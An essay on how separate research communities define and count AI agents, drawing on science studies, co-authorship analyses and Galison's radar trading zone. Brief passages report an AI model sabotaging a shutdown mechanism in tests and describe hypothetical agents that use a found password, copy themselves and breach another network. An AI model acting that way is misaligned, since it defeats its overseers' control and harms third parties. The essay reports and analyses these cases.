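# How separate communities come to share AI safety concepts, or fail to: the case of agent boundaries

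## What is an agent boundary, and who needs to agree on it?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message, then observing the results and acting again. An agent boundary separates one agent from another. It determines what counts as part of each agent and how many agents there are. People rarely have to draw such boundaries around each other because each person has a separate body. Software has no body to mark its boundary, and it can copy itself, pass work to other software and stop running when the work is done.

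Machine learning researchers, security engineers and lawyers all have reasons to draw a boundary around an agent, and they tend to draw it in different places. Each group is a separate community with its own vocabulary, standards of proof, venues and training. Historians and sociologists of science have studied for decades how such communities work together, and their findings bear on whether these three will ever share an agent boundary, or need to.

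### An unauthorised login

Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare prices for a new boiler. The assistant passes part of the job to a second program, which runs on another company's model. That program finds a former employer's password in the user's files, uses it to log in to a trade-only price database, and returns the figures. Nobody had given it permission to use the database.

A *model* is a trained network, identified by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. On its own, it only turns inputs into outputs. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own memory and context (the text the model is processing at that moment). One configuration can run as thousands of instances at once (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, *AI Identity*, 2026). An instance is not the same as a particular machine, because a single conversation can move between chips in different data centres.

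The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting. A *tool* is anything the scaffold lets the model act with, such as a browser. The model outputs a request for an action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next round. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats the scaffold as determining what information is available to the model at any moment. One consequence is that the character of a "helpful assistant focused on privacy" is active only while words about privacy are in its context.

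The second piece of software in the story is a *subagent*, an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so the assistant is the subagent's user.

*Principal* is an awkward word because it has two meanings. Lawyers use it for the person on whose behalf an agent acts, which here is the human. Security engineers use it for any entity that a system can authenticate and give permissions to, so the assistant and the subagent can be principals too. Otsuka and colleagues use both meanings, writing of organisations that treat agents as "independent identity principals" and, a few pages later, of tracing authority back to "a principal with legal standing".

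### What the line has to settle

To say who logged in to the database, one has to know which components are inside the agent. The weights presumably are, but it is harder to say whether the scaffold, the memory and the password are. Feng and colleagues define an AI agent broadly, as a compound software system that includes one or more models. Under that definition, the assistant and its subagent could be a single agent running on two companies' models. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent (its instructions, persona, tool access and credentials), the workload (the process running on a particular server) and the delegated authority that any of these may carry from a person. So "the second company's model logged in", "the price-checking subagent logged in" and "a process on this server logged in" can all be true of the same event. How someone tries to prevent the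 next login will depend on which of these descriptions they start from.

How many agents there are is a separate question. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a fictional case set in 2030 that resembles the boiler story but is more serious. A user agrees to let a home assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's AI and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and the log lists a version of the assistant that nobody claims. It is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and whether the small ones are agents at all or parts of something larger.

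The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a virtual entity that belongs to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. If we count agents by thread, the assistant and its subagent are two when each keeps its own. This works well enough until someone copies a whole conversation. The two threads then share one past, and it isn't obvious which, if either, is the original agent.

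Another question is on whose behalf each agent acts. The user asked the assistant for prices, and the assistant asked the subagent. Otsuka and colleagues want each link in such a chain to narrow the permissions passed along it, never to widen them. By that rule, the subagent had no authority for the login because the user had none to pass on. An engineer can use the rule to work out what the system should have blocked, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the database's owner.

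Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The eighteen copies might be one agent or eighteen, even though all of them clearly work for the same householder. Arbel and colleagues separate these two questions by distinguishing "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity ties an AI's act to a human, however many AIs took part. Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into discrete, lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identity still takes some sorting, because someone has to tell one householder's agents from the neighbour's, but it doesn't require deciding whether the eighteen copies are one agent or eighteen.

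### What each community needs the answer for

Machine learning researchers need an agent boundary to predict behaviour and to change it through training. If the subagent's model tends to try any password it finds, whatever scaffold surrounds it, the remedy is to retrain the model, and the change will reach every instance that runs on the new weights. If the model did so only because the assistant had told it to get the prices by any means, retraining it may miss the cause. Where researchers draw the boundary also affects what they expect an AI system to protect. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by the research group Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt told them that the computer held "the only copy of you". Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some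 models' self-interest extends to their copies. That may be right, but a line about never running again also makes the prompt more dramatic, and the result as they report it doesn't separate the two explanations.

Security engineers need a unit whose access they can grant and revoke, preferably within minutes and without locking out the user. In the boiler story, the database's log may show only the former employer's account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency, calls for each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it, because shared credentials leave gaps in accountability. But by the figures that Otsuka and colleagues report, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for software. Engineers also haven't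 settled where to draw the boundary. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues were still asking industry, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whether an agent's identity should follow hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and whether it should last or expire with the task.

Lawyers need the answer to assign responsibility. The user, the assistant's maker and the second company could each be held responsible for the login, and each can blame the others. Whether lawyers also need to count agents is disputed. Jack Balkin, a legal scholar whom Arbel and colleagues quote, holds that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. On that view, it is enough to know for whom the software acted. Arbel and colleagues reply that owners can't foresee or watch everything an agent does, so the law will sometimes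 have to put pressure on the agent itself, for instance by confiscating its assets. To show that this pressure has to reach the right target, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, with Anna always taking the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content so long as either gets her way, punishing one alone also fails, and the law has to treat the pair as a single agent. The argument assumes that AI agents have goals stable enough for legal incentives to work on, which is a strong assumption about a subagent that exists for four minutes.

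The communities wouldn't need to agree on any of this if they worked in isolation. But a lawyer who wants to establish which agent used the database will start from logs that security engineers designed, and if those logs record one shared key for forty subagents, no legal theory of agency will identify which one used it. An engineer deciding how much access to grant may rely on a safety test that researchers ran on the bare model, without the scaffold or the other company's subagent. Legislators face the same difficulty. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to assess the risk that a model evades their control. Arbel and colleagues observe that the law doesn't specify how to attribute the evasion when a system spans millions of instances and starts subagents of its own. So the people who use one another's results need to agree, at least on what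 they pass to one another.

### What "converging" could mean

The claim that these communities are converging on what an agent is could mean that they have come to share a definition. If they did, a researcher, an engineer and a lawyer who were told the boiler story would all place the same components inside the agent and count the same number of agents.

It could also mean that they share a procedure but interpret it differently. Suppose that whenever an agent starts a subagent, the scaffold issues a new identifier and records who made the request. The engineer uses the identifier to cut off access, the lawyer uses it as evidence, and the researcher uses it to sort data about behaviour. They could work together this way for years without agreeing on what an agent is.

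Two ideas from the study of science describe arrangements of this kind. A *trading zone*, the historian of physics Peter Galison's term, is a place or practice in which groups coordinate action locally without agreeing on what things ultimately mean. In *Trading Zone*, Galison borrows from anthropologists, who describe peoples that trade successfully while disagreeing about the significance of the goods and even about what the exchange means. A *boundary object* is a thing or concept loose enough for each community to use in its own way and stable enough for all to recognise as the same. (The boundary here is between communities and is unrelated to the boundary of an agent.) Star and Griesemer (1989) wrote that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation" when they introduced this idea in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*.

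The communities might instead share only a word, without a common definition or procedure. "Agent" has long been at risk of this. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, recalls a 1995 warning that the word might become a "noise term" and compares two recent papers from the same AI conference. The agents in one are language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while those in the other learn games like hide and seek by trial and error.

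Some agreement has since emerged within one community. The programmer Simon Willison once crowdsourced 211 definitions of "agent" and sorted them, with a model's help, into 13 groups. By September 2025, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) judged that people who build with large language models (LLMs) had settled on one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He added that people outside that field still meant other things, such as replacements for staff. Weeks later Willison (2025) recorded OpenAI's version, a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". That concerns whom the agent works for, a question the first definition doesn't address. Willison had considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it, because a subagent gets its goal from another model.

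Official bodies and AI companies also differ on whether "agentic AI" requires more than one agent. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally reserves the term for systems of several coordinated agents. The EU's data protection supervisor does much the same, according to Osmond and Jego's *Mind the Gap* (2026), whereas Google and Anthropic use the term for a single system with tools. Anyone who follows the OECD's usage therefore has to know how many agents a system contains before calling it agentic AI.

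Such a word needs more than a flexible meaning to be a boundary object. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, objected to applying the term on the basis of flexibility alone, which is one of three components. The other two are the structure of the work and information needs around the object, and the movement between its loose common use and its more tailored uses. A word that everyone interprets freely, with no shared work depending on it, has only the first component.

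Communities that share only a word can still appear to share a concept, because the visible signs are the same. People attend each other's workshops, cite each other's papers and put "agent" in the titles of their standards. Suppose the boiler assistant came with a contract under which "the agent" will not use third-party services without permission. The developer who signed it meant the assistant, and thinks of the subagent as another company's product. The user's lawyer took the phrase to cover everything that the request set in motion. The security team registered two agents and wrote a policy for one. All of them approved the wording, and they might not have noticed that they disagreed about its meaning until the database's owner asked who had logged in.

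## How divided are the communities working on AI safety?

AI safety is research into preventing harm from AI systems, though researchers disagree about which harms count. The closest field is AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and the effects of AI on society. Two recent studies measure how far apart these two communities are. Both leave out most work by security engineers and lawyers, so they don't measure the division between the people who draw agent boundaries, but they give an idea of how separate two groups can remain while studying many of the same systems.

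### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues. Most of the venues were large conferences on machine learning or language processing, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security. From surveys of each field, they compiled 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. On a hand-labelled test set, this filter caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also let in many irrelevant papers. They therefore had a language model judge each remaining paper's main topic from its title and abstract, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

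They then labelled each paper by its keywords. The 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and the 609 in between counted as mixed. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They also built a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, linking co-authors.

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency to collaborate within one's own group, as the share of links that join two authors with the same label. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. These percentages are exactly consistent if the count leaves out every link to a mixed author. For every 100 links between safety and ethics there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. Random pairing among the same safety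 and ethics authors would give about 51%, so the preference for one's own group is real. But the 83.1% leaves out mixed authors, who make up 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network, slightly more than half.

It is unclear how much that group connects the two communities. Someone could count as mixed without ever having spoken to anyone who works on fairness. One paper on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and another on detecting hate speech would be enough, because "jailbreaking" is on the safety list and "hate speech" is on the ethics list.

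Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety author to each ethics author. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. They conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a few central people.

Their own control weakens this conclusion. When they shuffled the labels at random and left the links alone, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. So almost all of the concentration would appear however one divided these researchers into two groups. A few prolific people connect researchers across the whole network, including safety researchers to one another. Losing them would damage all of these connections, including those between safety and ethics.

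Another measure is the share of author pairs connected within five links. It was 16.9% for pairs with one author from each field, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, which again points to some separation. The appendix to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* gives the figures within each field: 23.6% for two safety authors, but only 15.0% for two ethics authors. An ethics researcher is thus slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, so AI ethics isn't a close-knit bloc.

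The appendix also reproduces the instructions to the language model, which told it not to count protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats as AI safety. This filter removed many security engineers before the counting began, which limits what the study can show about how they relate to safety researchers. Co-authorship also records only who writes together, and people can read and use each other's work for years without writing a paper together.

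### Shared problems, separate people

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped what the AI ethics and AI safety communities write about, sorting papers by origin instead of by keyword. Their ethics set was the 1,770 papers published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from selected laboratories and researchers. One of the two authors then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and three remedies.

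Much of the overlap was in problems with the technology itself. Both fields worry about unreliable benchmarks, models that nobody can explain, weak governance and data of unknown origin. But they often want different things from the same work. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want to use them to prevent failures. Some methods have hardly spread from one field to the other. Ethics researchers commonly involve the people a system affects in designing it, but safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers study how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but ethics researchers don't.

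The wording of safety and ethics abstracts has grown more alike over the years, with safety moving towards the ethics average. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read this as possible convergence but point out that AI writing tools may simply be making everyone's prose more uniform.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of dealing with the tension. The two sides can try to discredit each other, refuse to engage, share venues while talking past one another, or practice "critical bridging", which means mapping their disagreements openly while cooperating where possible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the last. Bridging could mean connecting communities, reconciling worldviews or working on shared problems, and they argue for working on shared problems. For example, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher could design a better benchmark together without first agreeing about humanity's long-term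 future. They expect this kind of work to bring the communities closer.

That last step is a prediction that their mapping doesn't test. They didn't study communities because that would take sociological and anthropological work beyond the scope of their paper. That limit is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that problems are the better place to start. Roytburg and Miller, who looked at much the same years, also found that the two fields share many themes, but their authors were still divided. So shared problems haven't been enough to bring people together. Perhaps someone has to organise the joint work. Roytburg and Miller suggest, among other things, a benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaking and treats groups fairly, and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together.

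### What does "AI safety" cover?

All these counts depend on how one defines AI safety, and the field hasn't settled on a definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three. On the "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On the "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. On the "Engineering Conception", AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in built systems and manages their risks, and work belongs to the field if it uses safety engineering's methods.

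They observe that many researchers would accept the first answer if asked, but behave as though the second or third were true. To describe this, they borrow a distinction from philosophy. The *manifest* concept is the one people believe they are applying, and the *operative* concept is the one that actually governs their use of the word. The Wikipedia entry on AI safety reflected both, defining the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adding that it was particularly concerned with existential risks.

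Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, partly on explanatory grounds, that the Safety Conception should be the operative one too. Techniques for making models robust or interpretable apply to today's systems as well as future ones and have no special tie to catastrophe, so the Catastrophic Conception would exclude much of what safety researchers do. It would also hide the causes that catastrophic and lesser harms share. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text. The Engineering Conception excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reason to seek power, as well as proposals for licensing powerful models, both of which most people in the field regard as central.

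The rest of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case is practical. They imagine three research communities, one organised around each conception, and ask which would reduce harm most. The first community does best because it funds projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. Real funders don't know which projects will prevent the most harm, though, and may do better with specialised fields that each understand one kind of harm well. A narrower field might also keep work on unlikely disasters from losing out to problems already in the news. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophic risks would still get priority wherever they deserved it, only not automatically. They suspect that work on these risks won't turn out to have more merit than the alternatives. Someone who expects the opposite has less reason to accept the merger, so the dispute over the word depends partly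 on what people believe about the risks.

They propose that both kinds of work share the same conferences, that funders not insist on a link to catastrophe, and that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The broad definition still wouldn't cover all of AI ethics. They exclude questions about who may legitimately hold power over others and about justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed, since neither is mainly about reducing harm.

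*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study from August 2026, treats the confusion as less of a problem. It combines an analysis of safety experiments, a map of collaborations and a reading of job advertisements. It finds that people with mixed credentials connect universities to companies, and that employers advertise jobs whose content remains fundamentally uncertain. The study argues that this ambiguity is productive because AI safety is a "space between fields", a trading zone in which universities, companies, non-profits and governments can work together and exchange resources.

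This is plausible for the name of a field. A university and a company can both hire for "AI safety" without agreeing whether hate speech is part of it, and a definition strict enough to settle that question might drive one of them away. Some of the ambiguity may also be convenient for companies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that they can use a narrow meaning of safety to look responsible while resisting regulation. Ambiguity seems less likely to help when a word like "agent" appears in an access policy or a contract, because someone eventually has to act on one reading.

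### Measuring a gap in vocabulary

Co-authorship doesn't measure whether two communities would understand each other if they met. In *Finding Cultural Holes* (2014), Vilhena, Foster and colleagues proposed a way to measure at least part of this. A cultural hole is a barrier to communication that comes from differences in interests, expertise and language. They sorted papers from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals, into fields by their citations, counted the phrases in each field's papers, and calculated how efficiently a writer in one field could communicate with a reader in another.

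The method comes from information theory. To send messages in as few bits as possible, a writer gives short codes to common words and long codes to rare ones. The ideal code for a word with probability *p* has a length of −log₂ *p* bits, so a word that makes up half of all text gets one bit and a word that makes up a quarter gets two. Now suppose that the reader's codebook suits a different field. Words that the writer uses constantly may have long codes in it, and the message becomes longer. West and Portenoy, in *Delineating Fields Using Mathematical Jargon*, write the efficiency of communication from field *i* to field *j* as

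$$E_{ij}=\frac{-\sum_{x} p_i(x)\log_2 p_i(x)}{-\sum_{x} p_i(x)\log_2 p_j(x)}$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the share of word $x$ in the writer's field and $p_j(x)$ its share in the reader's. The top line is the average code length per word when the writer and reader belong to the same field. The bottom line is the average length when the reader expects the other field's word frequencies. If the two fields use words equally often, the ratio is 1. The more their frequencies differ, the closer it gets to 0.

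Suppose that security engineers and contract lawyers had only two words, "credential" and "liability". Engineers use "credential" three-quarters of the time and "liability" one-quarter, and lawyers do the reverse. In the engineers' code, "credential" takes 0.415 bits and "liability" takes 2, so the engineers' text averages 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits per word. (Fractions of a bit make sense as averages over long messages.) In the lawyers' code the lengths are swapped, and the same text averages 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0.415 = 1.60 bits per word. The efficiency is 0.81 / 1.60, or about 0.51, which means the engineers' text is roughly twice as long in the lawyers' code as in their own.

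The efficiency can differ between the two directions. If the lawyers used the two words equally often, it would be 0.81 from engineers to lawyers and 0.83 from lawyers to engineers.

West and Portenoy applied the formula to 103 mathematical symbols in 266,906 papers. They report "jargon distances", which appear to be one minus the efficiency. Experimental nuclear physics and experimental high-energy physics were only 0.033 apart, while computer science and experimental high-energy physics were 0.171 apart. Vilhena and colleagues used ordinary words and phrases instead, and found the ecological sciences "balkanized by jargon" and the social sciences relatively integrated. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.697 between distance in vocabulary and distance in citations across fields of physics, mathematics and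 computing.

Such gaps don't necessarily close with time, even between fields that need each other. *Do medicine and cell biology talk to each other?* compared the words in titles and abstracts from the *Journal of Cell Biology* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On an index where 100 means identical vocabulary, their similarity fell from 38 in 1975 to 12 in 2015. Specialists also have some reason to keep their jargon. Reagans, Burt and Liu note in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance* that it can strengthen the bond within a group while hindering communication with other groups.

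The measure has a serious limitation for agent boundaries, because it compares how often people use words and not what they mean by them. If machine learning researchers and lawyers wrote "agent" equally often, the word would add nothing to the measured distance between them, even if one group meant a trained model with tools and the other meant anyone who acts on another's behalf. Readers notice the kind of vocabulary gap that Vilhena and colleagues measure, because they meet an unfamiliar word and look it up, but they can easily miss a difference in meaning when the word is familiar.

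### When do groups settle on one name?

Psychologists and physicists have studied how people come to share a word when nobody is in charge. Much of this work uses the naming game, which began as a computer simulation. *The influence of social status and network structure on consensus building* describes a version in which two neighbours in a network meet and one offers a name for an unknown object, inventing one if necessary. If the other doesn't know the name, they add it to their list of names. If they do know it, both keep that name and forget all the others. Agreement can spread through the network from these encounters.

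Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran a similar game with people online. In each round, participants were paired up, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their own choice and their partner's, and nobody told them how many others were playing. Centola and Baronchelli varied who could meet whom in groups of 24. Some participants had four fixed neighbours, either arranged around a ring or placed at random, and others could meet anyone in the group.

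When anyone could meet anyone, the whole group settled on a single name. When people met only fixed neighbours, they quickly agreed with those nearby and stuck to that name, so different names survived in different parts of the network. Research communities with their own conferences and journals are more like the groups with fixed neighbours than the mixed ones, so each would probably settle on its own usage early and see little wrong with it.

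Network structure also matters in smaller groups. *Team Talk* reports an experiment in which teams were less likely to develop shared jargon when one teammate handled most of the communication. If something similar holds for whole fields, a few well-connected authors could carry ideas between safety and ethics without giving the two fields a common language. However, a result about small teams is weak evidence about whole fields.

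An established name can also change. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, had 194 people play the naming game in ten groups. Once a group had settled on a name, a committed minority working for the experimenters kept insisting on a different one. Minorities well below a quarter of the group failed to change the convention. At about a quarter, the new name could spread to most of the others. This threshold depends on the game, so we can't conclude that a quarter of the people who write about AI agents could impose a definition on the rest. The participants were attached to the old name only by habit, and they met the committed players repeatedly, whereas a lawyer may go months without meeting a security engineer.

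Naming a face is also an unusually easy problem, because it makes no difference to a participant whether the face is called Mary or Susan. *Evolution of language* explains that the link between an object and its name is arbitrary, but once people have established a name, everyone gains by using it. With agent boundaries, each community has reasons to prefer its own definition, even if all of them would benefit from sharing one. If "the agent" includes every subagent it starts, a developer may have to answer for another company's software, and a security team may have to revoke forty sets of permissions instead of one.

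People facing that kind of choice coordinate less readily. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, had people play the Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but anyone who cooperates alone does badly. A standards body that adopts a shared definition before anyone else takes a similar risk. Simulations had suggested that tightly clustered networks would help people reach the better outcome, but the players reached it no more often in a clustered network than in a random one. *Synchronising institutions and value systems*, which models the spread of opinions, found that local interaction didn't produce agreement without some influence from institutions. It also warns against generalising between experiments on drawings, words and opinions, which applies equally to its own model. A definition of "agent" is probably more like an opinion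 than like a name for a face.

The naming game also gives players immediate feedback, which disputes about agents lack. Two players who type different names find out within seconds. *The emergence of consensus* describes an experiment by Bruno Galantucci in which pairs of participants in separate places had to meet in the same room of a simple on-screen building, and could communicate only through a device that prevented ordinary writing. They built a working system of signs from nothing, because they could see from each attempt to meet whether they had understood each other. The people who approved the boiler assistant's contract had no such test, because they had all accepted the same word.

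## How did radar physicists and engineers learn to work together?

During the Second World War, physicists and radio engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built radar sets together, although at first they could barely understand each other. Their collaboration is Peter Galison's best-known example of a trading zone. Later writers have drawn general lessons from it about cooperation between fields, so the details matter, including those that other groups would struggle to reproduce.

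### One word, several theories

In the 1980s many historians followed Thomas Kuhn, who had argued that the two sides of a scientific revolution use the same words with different meanings, so neither can fully translate the other. Philosophers call this incommensurability. Galison had found that instrument builders, experimenters and theorists in physics form three groups, each with its own journals, conferences and standards of proof. By Kuhn's criteria, these groups should have had as much trouble understanding one another as physicists on either side of a revolution. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison (2010) recalls getting a picture of science as "fragile, delaminating plywood" when he had wanted one as strong as a stone wall.

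Yet the groups did cooperate. In the early twentieth century, theorists disagreed about the nature of the electron's mass. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz both thought it came entirely from the electron's electromagnetic field, but Abraham pictured the electron as a rigid sphere and Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved. Einstein started from the behaviour of clocks and rulers and did not address the electron's structure. Meanwhile, experimenters sent fast electrons through electric and magnetic fields and measured how far their paths bent.

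All the theorists accepted that these measurements bore on their theories. When one set of results conflicted with Lorentz's theory, he wrote that he would have to abandon his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that the experimenter had done the work properly, but he still calculated predictions for experimenters to test. Galison concludes that these physicists needed to agree only on what to do with the electrons, magnets and photographic plates, and on which quantity each theory had to predict. They didn't need to share a concept of mass. Galison calls this kind of agreement local coordination.

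Galison drew on linguists' studies of contact languages to explain how people talk when they coordinate in this way. One of his examples is Police Motu, from what is now Papua New Guinea. The Motu traded pots and sea products for game, and used a simplified version of their language with their trading partners. Europeans and others who arrived from the 1870s learned the simplified version too. The colonial police, many of whom weren't native speakers, then extended it because running a colony required a larger vocabulary than trade. Some of the men they arrested had high status in their villages and brought the language home. It eventually became rich enough for radio programmes.

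Linguists call a reduced language of this kind a pidgin. If it grows until children can learn it as their first language, it becomes a creole. Galison thinks scientists go through similar stages, starting from a jargon of a few shared terms. Biochemistry has reached the last stage, because students can now train in it without first becoming biologists or chemists. Many such languages never get that far. Some of the Korean-English pidgins of the Korean War vanished when the fighting stopped. "Neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists had hoped to create after 1945, more or less vanished too.

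A textbook from the 1960s shows what a scientific pidgin can look like. The theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell planned one book on quantum field theory but ended up writing two. The first, meant partly for experimenters, teaches rules for calculating with Feynman diagrams, which are drawings of the ways particles can interact. The reader draws the diagrams for a collision, writes down a mathematical factor for each line and calculates how likely the collision is. The second, for theorists, proves why the rules work. The central symbol, ψ, describes a single particle in the first volume, but in the second it is an operator that can create and destroy particles at any point in space. An experimenter and a theorist can therefore agree on how photons scatter off electrons even if they disagree about what ψ stands for.

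### Room 4-133

The MIT Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, opened in late 1940. Radar sends out pulses of radio waves and detects their echoes, and shorter waves give a more accurate position. The laboratory's founders based their plans on the magnetron, a British device that produced waves about ten centimetres long.

Ordinary radio components didn't work with such short waves. A typical medium-wave broadcast has waves about 300 metres long, so a component a few centimetres long is tiny in comparison. At any instant the current is practically the same all the way along it, so an engineer can describe the component with a single number, such as its resistance. With a ten-centimetre wave, the current can flow forwards at one end of a short wire and backwards at the other, so "the current in the wire" has no single value. The wire also radiates its energy away. Galison (2001) writes in *Pragmatism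 at War* that the old components "simply became antennae". Engineers had to guide the waves through hollow metal pipes, called waveguides, and control them with copper boxes, slits and cylinders.

The engineers' methods for designing circuits were useless for these devices. The physicists had Maxwell's equations, which describe all electric and magnetic fields, and at first they expected to solve them for each new part. But the shapes were far more complicated than any they had dealt with before, and the engineers kept changing them. By the time a physicist understood one part, the engineers might have already replaced it.

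The laboratory's first staff worked in room 4-133, where they sat according to the part of the radar set they were building, whatever their profession. William Tuller, an electrical engineer, sat next to Henry Neher, a physicist who had studied cosmic rays. William Hall, who had recorded sound for the film studio Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, shared the corner for the display with a physicist from Yale. One experimental physicist defended this mixing because, he wrote, seminars seldom went into enough detail to be useful and written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread".

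The theorists were a partial exception. At first they had no place of their own in the laboratory and came in as consultants. Julian Schwinger, the theorist who features most in Galison's account, later worked in its theoretical section, but Harvard Magazine's *Remembering Towering Physicist Julian Schwinger (1918-1994)* (2018) reports that people rarely saw him at MIT because he worked late at night. They would leave problems on the blackboard, and he would sometimes solve them. The story comes from the physicist Roy Glauber, who spent part of the war at Los Alamos, so some of it may be hearsay. If it is even roughly true, one of the people who did most to connect the two professions may have needed only a steady supply of the engineers' problems, not daily work beside them.

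### What does an equivalent circuit leave out?

Schwinger and his colleagues began by using Maxwell's equations to derive rules that engineers could use. As the war went on, he adopted the engineers' habit of using *equivalent circuits*. A radio engineer designing an amplifier, for example, treats the loudspeaker as a black box and replaces it on paper with a simple circuit that would draw the same current at the same voltage. The engineer then doesn't have to calculate how the cardboard in the loudspeaker vibrates.

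A sealed box with two terminals might contain two 6-ohm resistors in parallel, connected in series with a 3-ohm resistor. The parallel pair has a combined resistance of 3 ohms, so the total is 6 ohms. Anyone who connects a battery and a meter to the terminals will get the same readings as from a box with one 6-ohm resistor, and can use that single resistor in any calculation of how the box affects the rest of the circuit. But they can't tell from the readings how many resistors the box holds or which is getting hottest.

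Schwinger did something similar for waveguides. Suppose that a thin metal plate partly blocks the pipe. Close to the plate the field is very intricate, but farther away these details die out, leaving one wave that continues down the pipe and another that has bounced back. A coil or capacitor connected across an ordinary pair of wires can have the same effect on a wave travelling along them. If its strength is $b$, on a scale adjusted to the wires, and nothing farther along sends the wave back, the share of the power that it reflects is

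$$R=\frac{b^2}{4+b^2}$$

A physicist can work out $b$ for the plate once, from Maxwell's equations, and give the number to an engineer. If $b$ is 1, the plate reflects one-fifth of the power. If the engineer adds an identical plate half a wavelength farther along, the two values of $b$ at that distance add up to 2, and the plates together reflect 4/8, or half, of the power. The engineer needs only school arithmetic to find this, but without the equivalent circuit, someone would have to solve Maxwell's equations again for a pipe with two plates.

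Both professions gave something up. The physicists stopped trying to know the field everywhere inside the device, which is what they had meant by solving the problem. The value of $b$, for example, does not show where the field is strongest. The engineers kept their diagrams and familiar algebra, but the numbers now came from the physicists' field theory, and the symbols lost their plain meaning. A coil in the diagram did not stand for a real coil in the pipe, and the voltages and currents no longer matched anything the engineers could measure with an ordinary meter.

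Galison insists that this wasn't translation, because a translator starts with something people can already say in one language. Schwinger's "glossary" matched calculated quantities with pieces of copper, and both were new to physicists and engineers. By the end of the war, microwave physics had become its own field, which students could learn without starting from either parent subject.

In *What can particle physicists count on?*, a symposium on his book *Image and Logic*, Galison (1999) suggests that the physicists supplied the vocabulary of this language and the engineers supplied the grammar, the rules for combining things. The example of the two plates fits the claim about grammar well, but the claim about vocabulary is less convincing, since coils and capacitors belong to the engineers' vocabulary too.

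### From radar back to the electron

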